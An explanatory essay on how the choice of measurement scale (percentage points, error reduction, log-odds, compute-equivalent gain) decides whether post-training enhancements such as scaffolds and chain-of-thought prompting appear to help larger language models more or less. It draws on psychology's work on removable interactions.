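# Ceiling effects and the choice of measurement scale in judging whether enhancement gains shrink as models grow

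## How a gain is measured at different model sizes

The expensive stage of building a large language model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. Cheaper techniques applied afterwards can improve the model's results a good deal without another full pre-training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called these techniques post-training enhancements ("enhancements" for short) and sorted them into five kinds: giving the model tools, changing the prompt, wrapping the model in a scaffold (a program that structures its reasoning or runs it as an agent), choosing among several candidate answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

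One example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on arithmetic and factual questions, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took roughly 20 times as much computation to pre-train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training run. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translator. Another example is answer selection on school maths, in which a model writes 100 solutions to each problem, a fine-tuned copy of it rates them, and the highest-rated solution becomes the answer. A model with 6 billion parameters and this rating step beat one with 175 billion parameters and no rating step, but used about 200 times more computation per question.

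Comparisons like these show that an enhancement can substitute for model size, measured in either parameters or training compute. Whether a larger model gains as much from the same enhancement as a smaller one is a separate question, and several groups have practical reasons to ask it.

Whether gains shrink as models grow matters to forecasters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that many forecasts of AI progress assume training efficiency improves smoothly whatever the amount of compute. If the gains from better methods grow with compute, a limit on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation also slows progress in training efficiency. If the gains shrink as compute grows, gains measured on small models overstate what the next large model will get. Gundlach and colleagues studied only training methods, but they think scaffolds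 could show the same dependence on compute.

Safety evaluators worry that somebody may later improve a model with a technique that did not exist when they tested it for dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and then adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a capability level below the dangerous one. The buffer needed depends on how much enhancements add to a model of that size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice already obliges its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning that bring out a model's best performance.

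In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that the gap between scaffolds shrinks as models improve, then ran three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. After Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder tasks was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, and 22 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the easier tasks, in the same cleaned data, the gaps did shrink as capability increased.

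The question also matters to anyone with a fixed budget. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, describe the choice as filling a single graphics card with a larger model or running a smaller one inside better software. The second option sometimes performs better. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best automatically built scaffold lifted GPT-5.4-mini above the unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks in the study.

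### Four measures of one gain

Let p be the baseline, the model's success rate without the enhancement, and q its success rate with it.

The percentage-point gain is q − p. Multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the number of extra tasks solved, which is what a firm with a thousand routine jobs a day wants to know.

Relative error reduction is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the baseline's errors that the enhancement removes. It suits work in which failures take the most effort, because a person has to find and repair each one.

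The log-odds of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, and it has no upper or lower limit. The log-odds gain is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p. The argument for using log-odds comes from educational testing. In item response theory, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), a logistic function, so the log-odds of a correct answer is θ − β. If this formula holds, an enhancement that adds 0.5 to the log-odds has added 0.5 to the ability, whether the model began at 50% or at 95%.

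AI researchers have adopted this approach almost unchanged. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same θ and β in its textbook on AI measurement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, which lets it compare models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach in more detail.

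The compute-equivalent gain expresses the improvement as training cost. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which an unenhanced model would match the enhanced score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The unit is the same for every benchmark, so researchers can compare gains on, say, a maths test and a coding test. The weak point is the estimate of C′, which may rest on only a straight line through two or three data points.

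Now take an enhancement that moves a small model from 50% to 60% and a large one from 90% to 94%.

| Measure | Small model, 50% to 60% | Large model, 90% to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 10 | 4 |
| Relative error reduction | 20% | 40% |
| Log-odds gain | 0.41 | 0.55 |

On a thousand tasks, the enhancement raises the small model's score from 500 to 600 and the large model's from 900 to 940. The large model gains fewer tasks, but the enhancement removes 40% of its failures, compared with 20% of the small model's. In log-odds, the large model's gain is a little over a third larger. These measures disagree only because they use different units. Psychologists, who met the problem decades before AI researchers did, call this kind of difference a removable interaction, meaning that a change of measurement scale can erase or reverse it while keeping every score in the same order.

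The table has no row for the compute-equivalent gain because calculating it would also require knowing how fast the unenhanced score rises with training compute around 50% and around 90%.

Sometimes a gain changes in the same direction on every measure. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The elaborate scaffold OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a baseline of 52.8%, and by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, from a baseline of 64.9%. The relative error reduction fell from 29% to 16%, and the log-odds gain from 0.57 to 0.25. The gain therefore shrank on all three measures, and the baselines are too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to explain it. The result is less clear for a scaffold that the table calls "Tools", whose gain fell from 10.4 points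 to 7.5 while its error reduction barely changed, from 22% to 21%.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores consistent with the OpenHands figures. They span 20 points across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, though the two sets of scaffolds differ. But the trend does not hold for every kind of task. When Hu and colleagues asked models to write whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from the more complex scaffold.

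A gain measured in log-odds is about as trustworthy as the logistic formula behind it, and real benchmarks depart from that formula. Suppose half the questions on a test are very easy for a model (log-odds of 4, or 98% correct) and half are very hard (log-odds of −4, or 2% correct), so the model scores 50%. If its ability rises by 1, it gets 99.3% of the easy questions and 4.7% of the hard ones. Its overall score increases to 52%, and the log-odds of that score increases by only 0.08. Guessing also distorts the measure, because a model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and the log-odds of that score overstates its ability.

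### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The reverse exercise is to fix the log-odds gain at 1 and vary the baseline.

| Baseline | Score with the enhancement | Gain in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 61% |

If the logistic formula holds, the enhancement changed the model's ability by the same amount in each row. In percentage points, the gain is close to zero at very low baselines, large near 50% and smaller again at high baselines, because a small log-odds gain d raises a baseline success rate p by roughly p(1 − p)d. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 1%.

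Differences look small when scores sit near the lowest value a test allows (a floor effect) or near the highest (a ceiling effect). Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the highest attainable score. With a baseline of 90%, no enhancement can add more than 10 points, and the true limit is often lower because a few mislabelled answers in the test's key put a perfect score out of reach. Relative error reduction accounts for headroom by dividing the gain by it, but it does not correct the floor effect, as the top row shows.

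As the LessWrong essay *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test made of questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences between models near that difficulty, but detects almost no differences between models well above or below it. Mixing difficulties widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the scores are noisier. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish them.

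Wang and Huang's experiment had both a floor effect and a ceiling effect. They ran five scaffolds, which they call harnesses, on 18 office-style and coding tasks with four small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and scored each run between 0 and 1. One way to test whether scaffolds matter more for larger models is to compare the gap between the best and worst scaffold at each size. That gap grew from 0.65 at the smallest size to 0.78 at the largest. But one scaffold, mini-swe-agent, requires a reply format that most of these models could not follow, and its scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.28 at every size. Because the worst score stayed near zero, the gap mostly reflects improvement in the best scaffold. Without mini-swe-agent, the gaps show no trend across the four sizes, at 0.53, 0.29, 0.79 and 0.32.

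A gain can also be measured as the lead of Wang and Huang's own scaffold, Mingbird, over a fixed rival called goose. This lead halved from 0.52 at the smallest model size to 0.26 at the largest. But at the largest size both scaffolds had perfect scores on six of the fifteen tasks, and on the other nine the lead was 0.44. Excluding the six tasks probably overcorrects, since dropping ties always widens the average gap. Wang and Huang concluded that their four sizes cannot settle whether the effect grows or shrinks. That seems right, because with so few tasks the estimated trend in the lead is compatible with either a fall or a slight rise.

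Switching to log-odds does not remove ceiling effects either. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) studies how ability in maths carries over between languages, using a statistical model that works in log-odds. It estimated an interaction of −0.265 between model size and a feature of the languages. A quarter of the model-and-language pairs scored above 90%, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, and the estimate shrank to −0.188. They attributed a quarter to a third of the original estimate to the ceiling and considered the rest genuine.

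### The performance curve

A performance curve plots scores against the logarithm of training compute, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. On a test where small models score near the bottom and large ones near the top, the curve for unenhanced models is S-shaped, with a steep middle and nearly flat ends.

If an enhancement is worth exactly ten times the compute at every model size, the curve for enhanced models is the old curve moved one step to the left. The horizontal distance between the two curves is one step everywhere, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10 for every model. The vertical distance is the gain in points, which starts near zero, widens through the steep part of the curve and shrinks again near the top. Epoch AI uses the same picture of a shifted curve in its newsletter to explain software progress in general, and calls compute multiplied by the efficiency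 gain "effective compute".

The constant log-odds example fits this picture if each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the unenhanced model's log-odds. The model with a baseline of 1% gains 1.7 percentage points. A model with about 40,000 times its compute has a baseline of 50% and gains 23 points. Another 160-fold increase in compute raises the baseline to 90% and reduces the gain to 6 points. Someone who tested only the first two models would report that the enhancement works better on larger models, while testing only the last two would lead to the opposite conclusion. The gain peaks at 24.5 points, for a model with a baseline of 38%.

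If a tenfold increase in compute adds s to the unenhanced model's log-odds, a log-odds gain of d equals a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(d/s). The two measures agree about whether a gain is growing only if s stays constant.

An enhancement can also make the curve steeper or shallower, and the compute-equivalent gain then becomes a function of compute, which is how Gundlach and colleagues define it. The gain also depends on whether it is measured at the enhanced or the unenhanced model's performance, as Davidson and colleagues warn. Suppose the unenhanced log-odds rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute and the enhanced log-odds by 1.5, with both starting at 0 for some small model. At 100 times that model's compute, the unenhanced model scores 2 and the enhanced model 3. An unenhanced model would need 1,000 times the small model's compute to reach 3, so the gain is 10. But the enhanced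 model reaches 2 with only 21.5 times the small model's compute, so the gain measured at that level is 4.6. If the curves are parallel, the two measurements give the same gain.

### Compounding and diminishing returns

An enhancement compounds if it multiplies effective training compute by a factor that holds steady or rises as compute grows. A developer who has an enhancement worth 5 and then quadruples the training compute ends up with 20 times the effective compute, and the factor of 5 is there again for the model after that. An enhancement runs into diminishing returns if the factor falls as compute grows, so that the enhanced and unenhanced curves draw together. At a factor of 1 they meet and the enhancement contributes nothing. (The phrase also has another use in this literature, for the case where a second or third enhancement adds less on top of the first than it would alone. Davidson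 and colleagues suspect that this happens too, but had too little data to check.)

On these definitions, an enhancement can compound while its gain in points shrinks, as in the stretch from 50% to 90% above. The opposite can also happen. On the same curve, where tenfold compute adds 1 to the log-odds, suppose an enhancement is worth 100 times the compute for the model at 1% but only 10 times for the model at 50%. The factor falls steeply, but the gain rises from 6 points to 23, because the smaller model starts near 0%, where a rise in log-odds adds few points.

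A rising compute-equivalent gain deserves the same suspicion, since it can result from the unenhanced curve flattening. If tenfold compute adds only 0.1 to the log-odds on some test, a log-odds gain of 1 converts into a factor of ten billion. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high figure may mean only that extra training compute does little for that benchmark. Where the unenhanced curve never reaches the enhanced score, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. This is true of many agent scaffolds, which let a model run code or browse the web, because no amount of pre-training lets a bare language model do either.

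## Memory experiments: which differences survive a change of measurement scale

Psychologists who study forgetting face a question much like whether enhancement gains shrink as models grow. They teach word lists to two groups, test recall soon afterwards and again later, and compare how much each group's recall falls. If one group's recall falls further, its members seem to forget faster. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (delay) depends on another (the group).

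Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that many conclusions about forgetting do not follow from the recall data used to support them. Experimenters use the chance of a correct answer to infer something they cannot observe, such as the quality of the information a person has stored. Usually they know only that better information makes a correct answer more likely, not the shape of the curve that connects the two. Loftus imagined an experiment in which recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, and drew four possible rising curves relating information quality to recall. Under two of the curves, the condition with the larger fall in recall also loses more information. Under the third the losses are equal, and under the fourth the other condition loses more.

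Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the argument with a formula. In their example, some people see each word five times and others see it once, and both groups take a test after a few hours and another after two days. If I is the amount of information in memory, in arbitrary units, the chance of recall is 1 − exp(−(I/50)^6). This curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep around I = 50.

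Suppose recall falls from 99% to 69% in the group that saw the words five times, and from 60% to 30% in the group that saw them once. Both groups lose 30 points, so on the percentage scale forgetting looks independent of how well people learned. Running the formula backwards shows that the first group lost 13.2 units (from 64.5 to 51.3) and the second lost 7.2 (from 49.3 to 42.1).

The formula can also make a large difference disappear. Suppose both groups lose 20 units, one going from 75 to 55 and the other from 60 to 40. Recall then falls from almost 100% to 83% in the better-trained group and from 95% to 23% in the other, a drop about four times as large.

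The problem also arises without scores near 0% or 100%, though such scores make these examples more striking. Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss response times in a word-recognition task, using a model in which a person accumulates evidence at some rate (the "drift rate") until there is enough to decide. With their constants, speeding up from 650 to 600 milliseconds raises the drift rate from about 0.16 to 0.21, while speeding up from 450 to 400 milliseconds raises it from about 0.47 to 0.70. The same 50-millisecond gain corresponds to a roughly five times larger increase in drift rate for the faster person, even though none of the four times is at a clear floor or ceiling.

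To find out how often published claims had this weakness, Wagenmakers and colleagues checked all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, none of which cited Loftus. They found 66 statistically significant interactions in two-by-two designs. They classified 20 as removable, though they had to judge 16 of those from a plot because the articles did not report enough tests. Another 42 were borderline because two of the four scores were about equal, and the classification depended on whether they were truly equal. Only four (6%) would survive any order-preserving change of measurement scale.

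### The interval test

Whether a change of measurement scale can reverse a comparison between two gains depends only on the order of the four scores. Suppose for now that the enhancement raises the small model's score from a to a′ and the large model's from b to b′. Let f be any order-preserving scale, such as log-odds, so that f(x) is greater than f(y) whenever x is greater than y. The two gains on that scale are f(a′) − f(a) and f(b′) − f(b).

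Suppose the small model's interval lies inside the large model's, so that b ≤ a and a′ ≤ b′, and the intervals are not identical. The large model's gain splits into three parts:

f(b′) − f(b) = [f(b′) − f(a′)] + [f(a′) − f(a)] + [f(a) − f(b)]

The middle part is the small model's gain. The outer parts cannot be negative, because f preserves order, and at least one is positive, so the large model gains more, whatever f is. If the large model's interval lies inside the small model's, the same argument with the letters swapped shows that the small model gains more.

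If neither interval contains the other, one model, say the small one, has the lower score both with and without the enhancement, so a < b and a′ < b′. The stretch from a to the lower of a′ and b then lies only in the small model's interval, and the stretch from the higher of a′ and b to b′ lies only in the large model's. We can make a new measurement scale by multiplying all distances within the first stretch by a factor K and leaving all other distances unchanged. This keeps every score in order and leaves the large model's gain unchanged, but a large enough K makes the small model's gain larger than the large model's. Applying a large enough K to the second stretch instead makes the large model's gain the larger one.

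For example, a small model might go from 50% to 70% and a large one from 60% to 75%, gains of 20 and 15 points. If each point between 70 and 75 counts triple, the large model's gain becomes 25 and the small model's stays at 20. If each point between 50 and 60 counts triple instead, the small model's gain becomes 40 and the large model's stays at 15.

If one model gains and the other loses on one measurement scale, the same is true on every other scale. In a medical example from *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007), women of normal weight who had ever used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who never had. Among obese women, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk of those who never had. No measurement scale can make the therapy's effect the same in both groups.

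The result about nested intervals comes from *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014). Geoffrey Iverson proves in an appendix that an interaction is removable when the same group leads in both conditions and the same condition leads in both groups.

Larger models usually have the higher baseline. When they do, the claim that gains shrink with model size holds on every measurement scale if the enhanced small model scores at least as high as the enhanced large one (a′ ≥ b′), because the small model's interval then contains the large model's. The claim that gains grow holds on every measurement scale if the large model scores no better than the small one without the enhancement but higher with it. If the large model scores higher both with and without the enhancement, either claim holds only on some measurement scales.

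The interval test is a demanding standard. In the OpenHands comparison by Hu and colleagues, the gain shrank in log-odds as well as in points. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 52.8% to 66.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 64.9% to 70.4%, so the intervals only partly overlap and some measurement scale reverses the result. That scale would have to give more weight to the 4 points between 66.4% and 70.4% than to the 12.1 points between 52.8% and 64.9%, and it is hard to see a reason for that in the middle of the test's range. A claim that fails the interval test rests on an assumption about measurement, which may be reasonable.

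Experimenters can sometimes arrange for the intervals to be nested. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend first finding how much study time each person needs to recall, say, half the list after an hour, and then varying the delay. All groups start from the same score, so if one later falls below another, it has lost more on every measurement scale. Two models of different sizes with the same baseline would allow the same comparison.

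Designs with more than two levels can reveal more. Loftus gives a hypothetical three-by-three table, which can be read as three model sizes at three levels of enhancement:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Weak enhancement | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strong enhancement | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Scores rise along every row and column, so the interval test cannot settle any comparison between two sizes. But no measurement scale makes the gains equal at all three sizes. If one did, every transformed score would be the sum of a value for the model and a value for the enhancement. The medium model with the strong enhancement (70%) scores higher than the large model with the weak one (65%), and the small model with the weak enhancement (45%) scores higher than the medium model with none (35%). If we add these two inequalities and cancel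 the shared terms, the small model with the strong enhancement should score higher than the large model with none, but it scores 50% against 55%. Loftus calls the condition that fails here "double cancellation".

### Ties and averages

The proof treats the four scores as exact, but real scores have sampling error. Ties at the top or bottom of a test are especially weak evidence of equal ability. On the recall curve above, 70 units of information give 99.95% recall and 75 units give 99.999%, so on a 20-word list both groups would almost certainly get every word right. Similarly, a small model that matches a large one at 100% may still be less able, by a difference the test can't detect.

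Floor effects can distort these comparisons too. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* compared people who had studied material two, four or six times. After a week, 9 of the 20 people who had studied it twice scored zero, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have hidden faster forgetting in that group.

The test also applies to a transformed average, not to an average of transformed scores, and the two differ when a benchmark gives partial credit. A model that scores 0.5 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, but squaring each score first gives averages of 0.25 and 0.5. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) studied a related problem in economics, where researchers assume that two groups would have changed equally without a policy. They proved that this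 assumption still holds after every order-preserving transformation of the outcome only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes.

### When linear and logistic models disagree

In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom proposed that performance depends on motivation multiplied by ability, so motivation should improve performance more in abler people. Ganzach, Saporta and Weber (2000), in *Interaction in Linear Versus Logistic Models*, tested this on 5,690 young Americans. They measured ability with an armed forces test and motivation by how many years of education people hoped and expected to complete. The outcome was whether they finished high school. Splitting the sample at the median of each measure gives the following graduation rates.

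| Ability | Low motivation | High motivation | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 56.9% | 83.4% | 26.5 | 1.33 |
| High | 81.5% | 98.1% | 16.6 | 2.46 |

Motivation makes more difference to people of low ability when the difference is measured in percentage points, which contradicts Vroom, but more difference to people of high ability when it is measured in log-odds, as Vroom predicted. The interaction also changed sign when Ganzach and colleagues used the full range of both measures. A linear model, which works in probabilities, estimated it at −0.075, and a logistic model, which works in log-odds, estimated it at +0.325, with both estimates several times their standard errors. Goodness of fit cannot decide between the models for the table, because both reproduce its four graduation rates exactly.

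By the interval test, such a reversal was possible because the two intervals overlap only between 81.5% and 83.4%. Ganzach and colleagues traced the reversal to the group with high ability and high motivation, whose graduation rate was so close to 100% that its log-odds were very large. When they subtracted 30 percentage points from every rate, both models showed a larger effect of motivation at low ability. The shifted intervals still only partly overlap, however, so some other measurement scale would reverse this result. Agreement between probabilities and log-odds is useful evidence, but it does not guarantee the same result on every scale.

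### Is there a natural measurement scale?

Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, argues for judging interactions in probabilities. If 40% of men and 60% of women vote, the natural description is a difference of 20 percentage points, although one could also report that women's odds of voting are 2.25 times men's. Mize found that 50 of 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* that looked for interactions in nonlinear models judged them only by the estimated coefficient. In a logistic model that coefficient is in log-odds, and it can have the opposite sign to the interaction in probabilities. Mize acknowledges that the advice assumes the researcher wants a conclusion about the outcome as measured.

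Loftus starts from the opposite assumption, that a response probability "is not intrinsically interesting" and matters only for what it indicates about some component of a theory. The theory then has to specify how the two are related. If it does so fully, researchers can convert their data and analyse the underlying quantity directly. A partial specification can also help. For instance, if the curve relating them is known to flatten as it rises, then a gap between two groups that widens towards higher scores is also a widening gap in the underlying quantity.

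A theory may offer several candidates for the underlying quantity. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that drift rate may be a better measure of mental processing than response time, but drift rate may depend on the firing of neurons, which depends on chemistry. Two effects that are additive at one of these levels may interact at another. The researchers conclude that there may be no single proper measurement scale, and that interactions specific to one scale should not be generalised to others. They do not object to the claim that older people forget more words over a week, as long as nobody reads it as a claim about memory itself.

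Berrington de González and Cox would choose the measurement scale to suit the purpose, and they put ease of interpretation ahead of removing interactions. They discuss a Swedish study of lung cancer. Compared with non-smokers without asbestos exposure, the risk was 21.7 times as high in smokers without asbestos exposure, 10.2 times as high in non-smokers exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high in smokers exposed to asbestos. The last figure would be about 221 if the two risks multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The observed risk was far below the multiplicative prediction and statistically compatible with the additive one. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive comparison was the relevant one for that purpose, and it gave no reason for a special programme, because smoking added about the same absolute risk with or without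 asbestos exposure.

Ganzach and colleagues prefer log-odds for testing Vroom's theory, partly because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but they prefer probabilities for policy. If raising motivation had the effect their table suggests, it would produce 265 more graduates per thousand young people of low ability and 166 more per thousand of high ability.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show that one organisation may need both the probability and log-odds scales. In their simulated example, a mentoring scheme reduces resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff. But if the high on-site resignation rate is a temporary effect of a pandemic, the company might do better to mentor remote staff, whose underlying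 inclination to leave fell further on the log-odds scale. That second decision relies on the logistic model correctly describing an inclination that nobody observed.

AI enhancements involve a similar choice. Percentage points are enough for counting the extra tasks solved. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a scaffold adds as much capability to the next model as to the current one needs a theory connecting scores to capability, and any errors in that theory carry over into the forecast.

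Where the theory is uncertain, researchers can at least check how much their conclusions depend on it. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis under several plausible transformations, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on wellbeing surveys, recommends doing this routinely. Bloome and Ang, in *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?*, provide inequalities for detecting when the sign of a difference changes between measurement scales. Garcia-Marques and colleagues caution that a result that holds under several transformations may still fail under another.

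## Chain-of-thought prompting on school maths: a gain that grew with size, then faded

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting seemed clearly to help larger models more on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems with about 1,300 test questions, each with a single number as its answer. A few years later, its gain on GSM8K had almost vanished for strong models. Both the growth and the fading depend partly on the measure, and the interval test from the memory research helps to identify the part that doesn't depend on it.

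### Written steps and majority votes

Language models at the time usually received a few solved examples before each question, showing only questions and final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning for eight such examples. A model given these examples writes its own reasoning before each answer, without further training.

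Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps themselves produced the gain, and found that the model benefited only when it wrote real reasoning before its answer. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% when the examples included reasoning. It scored 6.4% when the prompt led it to write a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer.

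Self-consistency has a model solve each problem several times and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 solutions to each problem, choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differed. Their baseline was a single chain-of-thought solution in which the model always chose the likeliest next word. Writing 40 solutions takes 40 times as much computation per question, although 5 or 10 bring most of the benefit.

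Taking a vote among a model's solutions can work even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer still comes up most often. Out of 40 solutions, about 12 would be right, while a wrong answer with a 10% chance would appear about 4 times. But if the model makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the vote usually returns that mistake. Voting therefore helps on problems where the right answer is the most frequent one but the model doesn't reach it every time. Weak models have few such problems, and so do very strong models, because they solve most problems reliably without a vote.

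### The 2022 results on four measures

Wei and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM, another Google model. The last four columns below come from their scores.

| PaLM size (parameters) | Ordinary examples | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Relative error reduction | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | 0.84 | −0.8% | −0.19 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 20.3 | 3.1 | 22% | 1.39 |
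| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 | 3.2 | 48% | 1.80 |

Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the score of the model with 8 billion parameters and greatly raised the scores of those with 62 and 540 billion. The claim that the gain is larger for the two bigger models therefore passes the interval test. The drop at 8 billion was about ten questions and could be chance, but all six LaMDA and GPT models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also scored lower, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. Even if the true effect at 8 billion were slightly positive, only a very strange measurement scale could make it as large as a rise from 9.6% to 29.9%.

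The comparison between 62 and 540 billion parameters fails the test, because the larger model scores higher both with and without chain of thought. The gain in points nearly doubles, the error reduction more than doubles and the log-odds gain rises by about 0.4, but the ratio of the score with chain of thought to the score without it is almost the same, at roughly three for both models.

The result reverses in another fairly natural unit, the number of questions needed per correct answer. This unit matters to someone who pays for every question and needs a certain number of correct answers. Chain of thought reduces the number from 10.4 to 3.3 for the 62-billion-parameter model, or 7.1 fewer questions, and from 5.6 to 1.8 for the 540-billion-parameter model, or 3.8 fewer.

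On MultiArith, an easier set of problems that still need several steps, the same two models showed a different pattern. The 62-billion model rose from 7.3% to 73.7% and the 540-billion model from 42.2% to 94.7%. The larger model gained less in percentage points (52.5 against 66.4) and in log-odds (3.20 against 3.57), but it removed a larger share of its errors (91% against 72%). The 8-billion model gained 11.6 points, so its failure to benefit on GSM8K did not hold for all maths problems.

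Wei and colleagues suggested that chain of thought helps most when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and performance without the technique improves little with model size. They also pointed out that gains are small where there is little headroom. On one-step problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with and without the technique. Either the limited headroom or the lack of multiple steps could explain why there was no gain.

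The number of parameters is also a rough guide to which models benefit. Wei and colleagues wrote that chain of thought improves scores only for models of around 100 billion parameters. But in their results it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, while LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, gained 7.8 points.

Self-consistency gave these results on GSM8K:

| Model (parameters) | One solution | Vote over 40 | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Relative error reduction | Log-odds gain |
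|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion) | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 1.78 | 3% | 0.61 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 1.62 | 13% | 0.62 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 1.32 | 41% | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues wrote that the gains on arithmetic from taking a majority vote over sampled answers become larger as models grow. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the score with voting to the score without it falls. In log-odds, voting helps UL2 and LaMDA equally, and the difference between their gains of 3.2 and 10.6 points is a floor effect.

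The three intervals do not overlap, so a suitable measurement scale could put the gains in any order. The models also differ in more than size, since UL2 has a different architecture and each model had its own training data. Wang and colleagues did find smaller gains for smaller models within the LaMDA family, which they attributed to abilities such as arithmetic that appear only in sufficiently large models.

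Gains in points and gains in log-odds differ more when scores are near the top of a test. On MultiArith the vote added 4.3 points for UL2, 23.9 for LaMDA and 4.6 for PaLM, which rose from 94.7% to 99.3%. The log-odds gain kept growing, from 0.39 to 1.06 to 2.07. A Codex model went from 96.2% to 100% on the same test, an infinite gain in log-odds, which is a good reason to distrust log-odds when only a few errors remain. On ARC-easy, an easy science test, the gain in points shrank steadily with size, from 8.2 to 4.0 to 1.1, while the log-odds gains of 0.37, 0.23 and 0.28 show no clear trend.

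The 2022 results firmly support only the narrow claim that, on GSM8K, chain of thought did nothing for the smallest models and helped the largest ones a great deal. Any claim that the gain kept growing among the models that did benefit, or that voting helps larger models more, is justified only with a reason to prefer one measurement scale over another.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

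Wei and colleagues called chain of thought an "emergent" ability, one that small models lack and larger models have, because it seemed to work only above a certain model size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps can come from how researchers score the answers.

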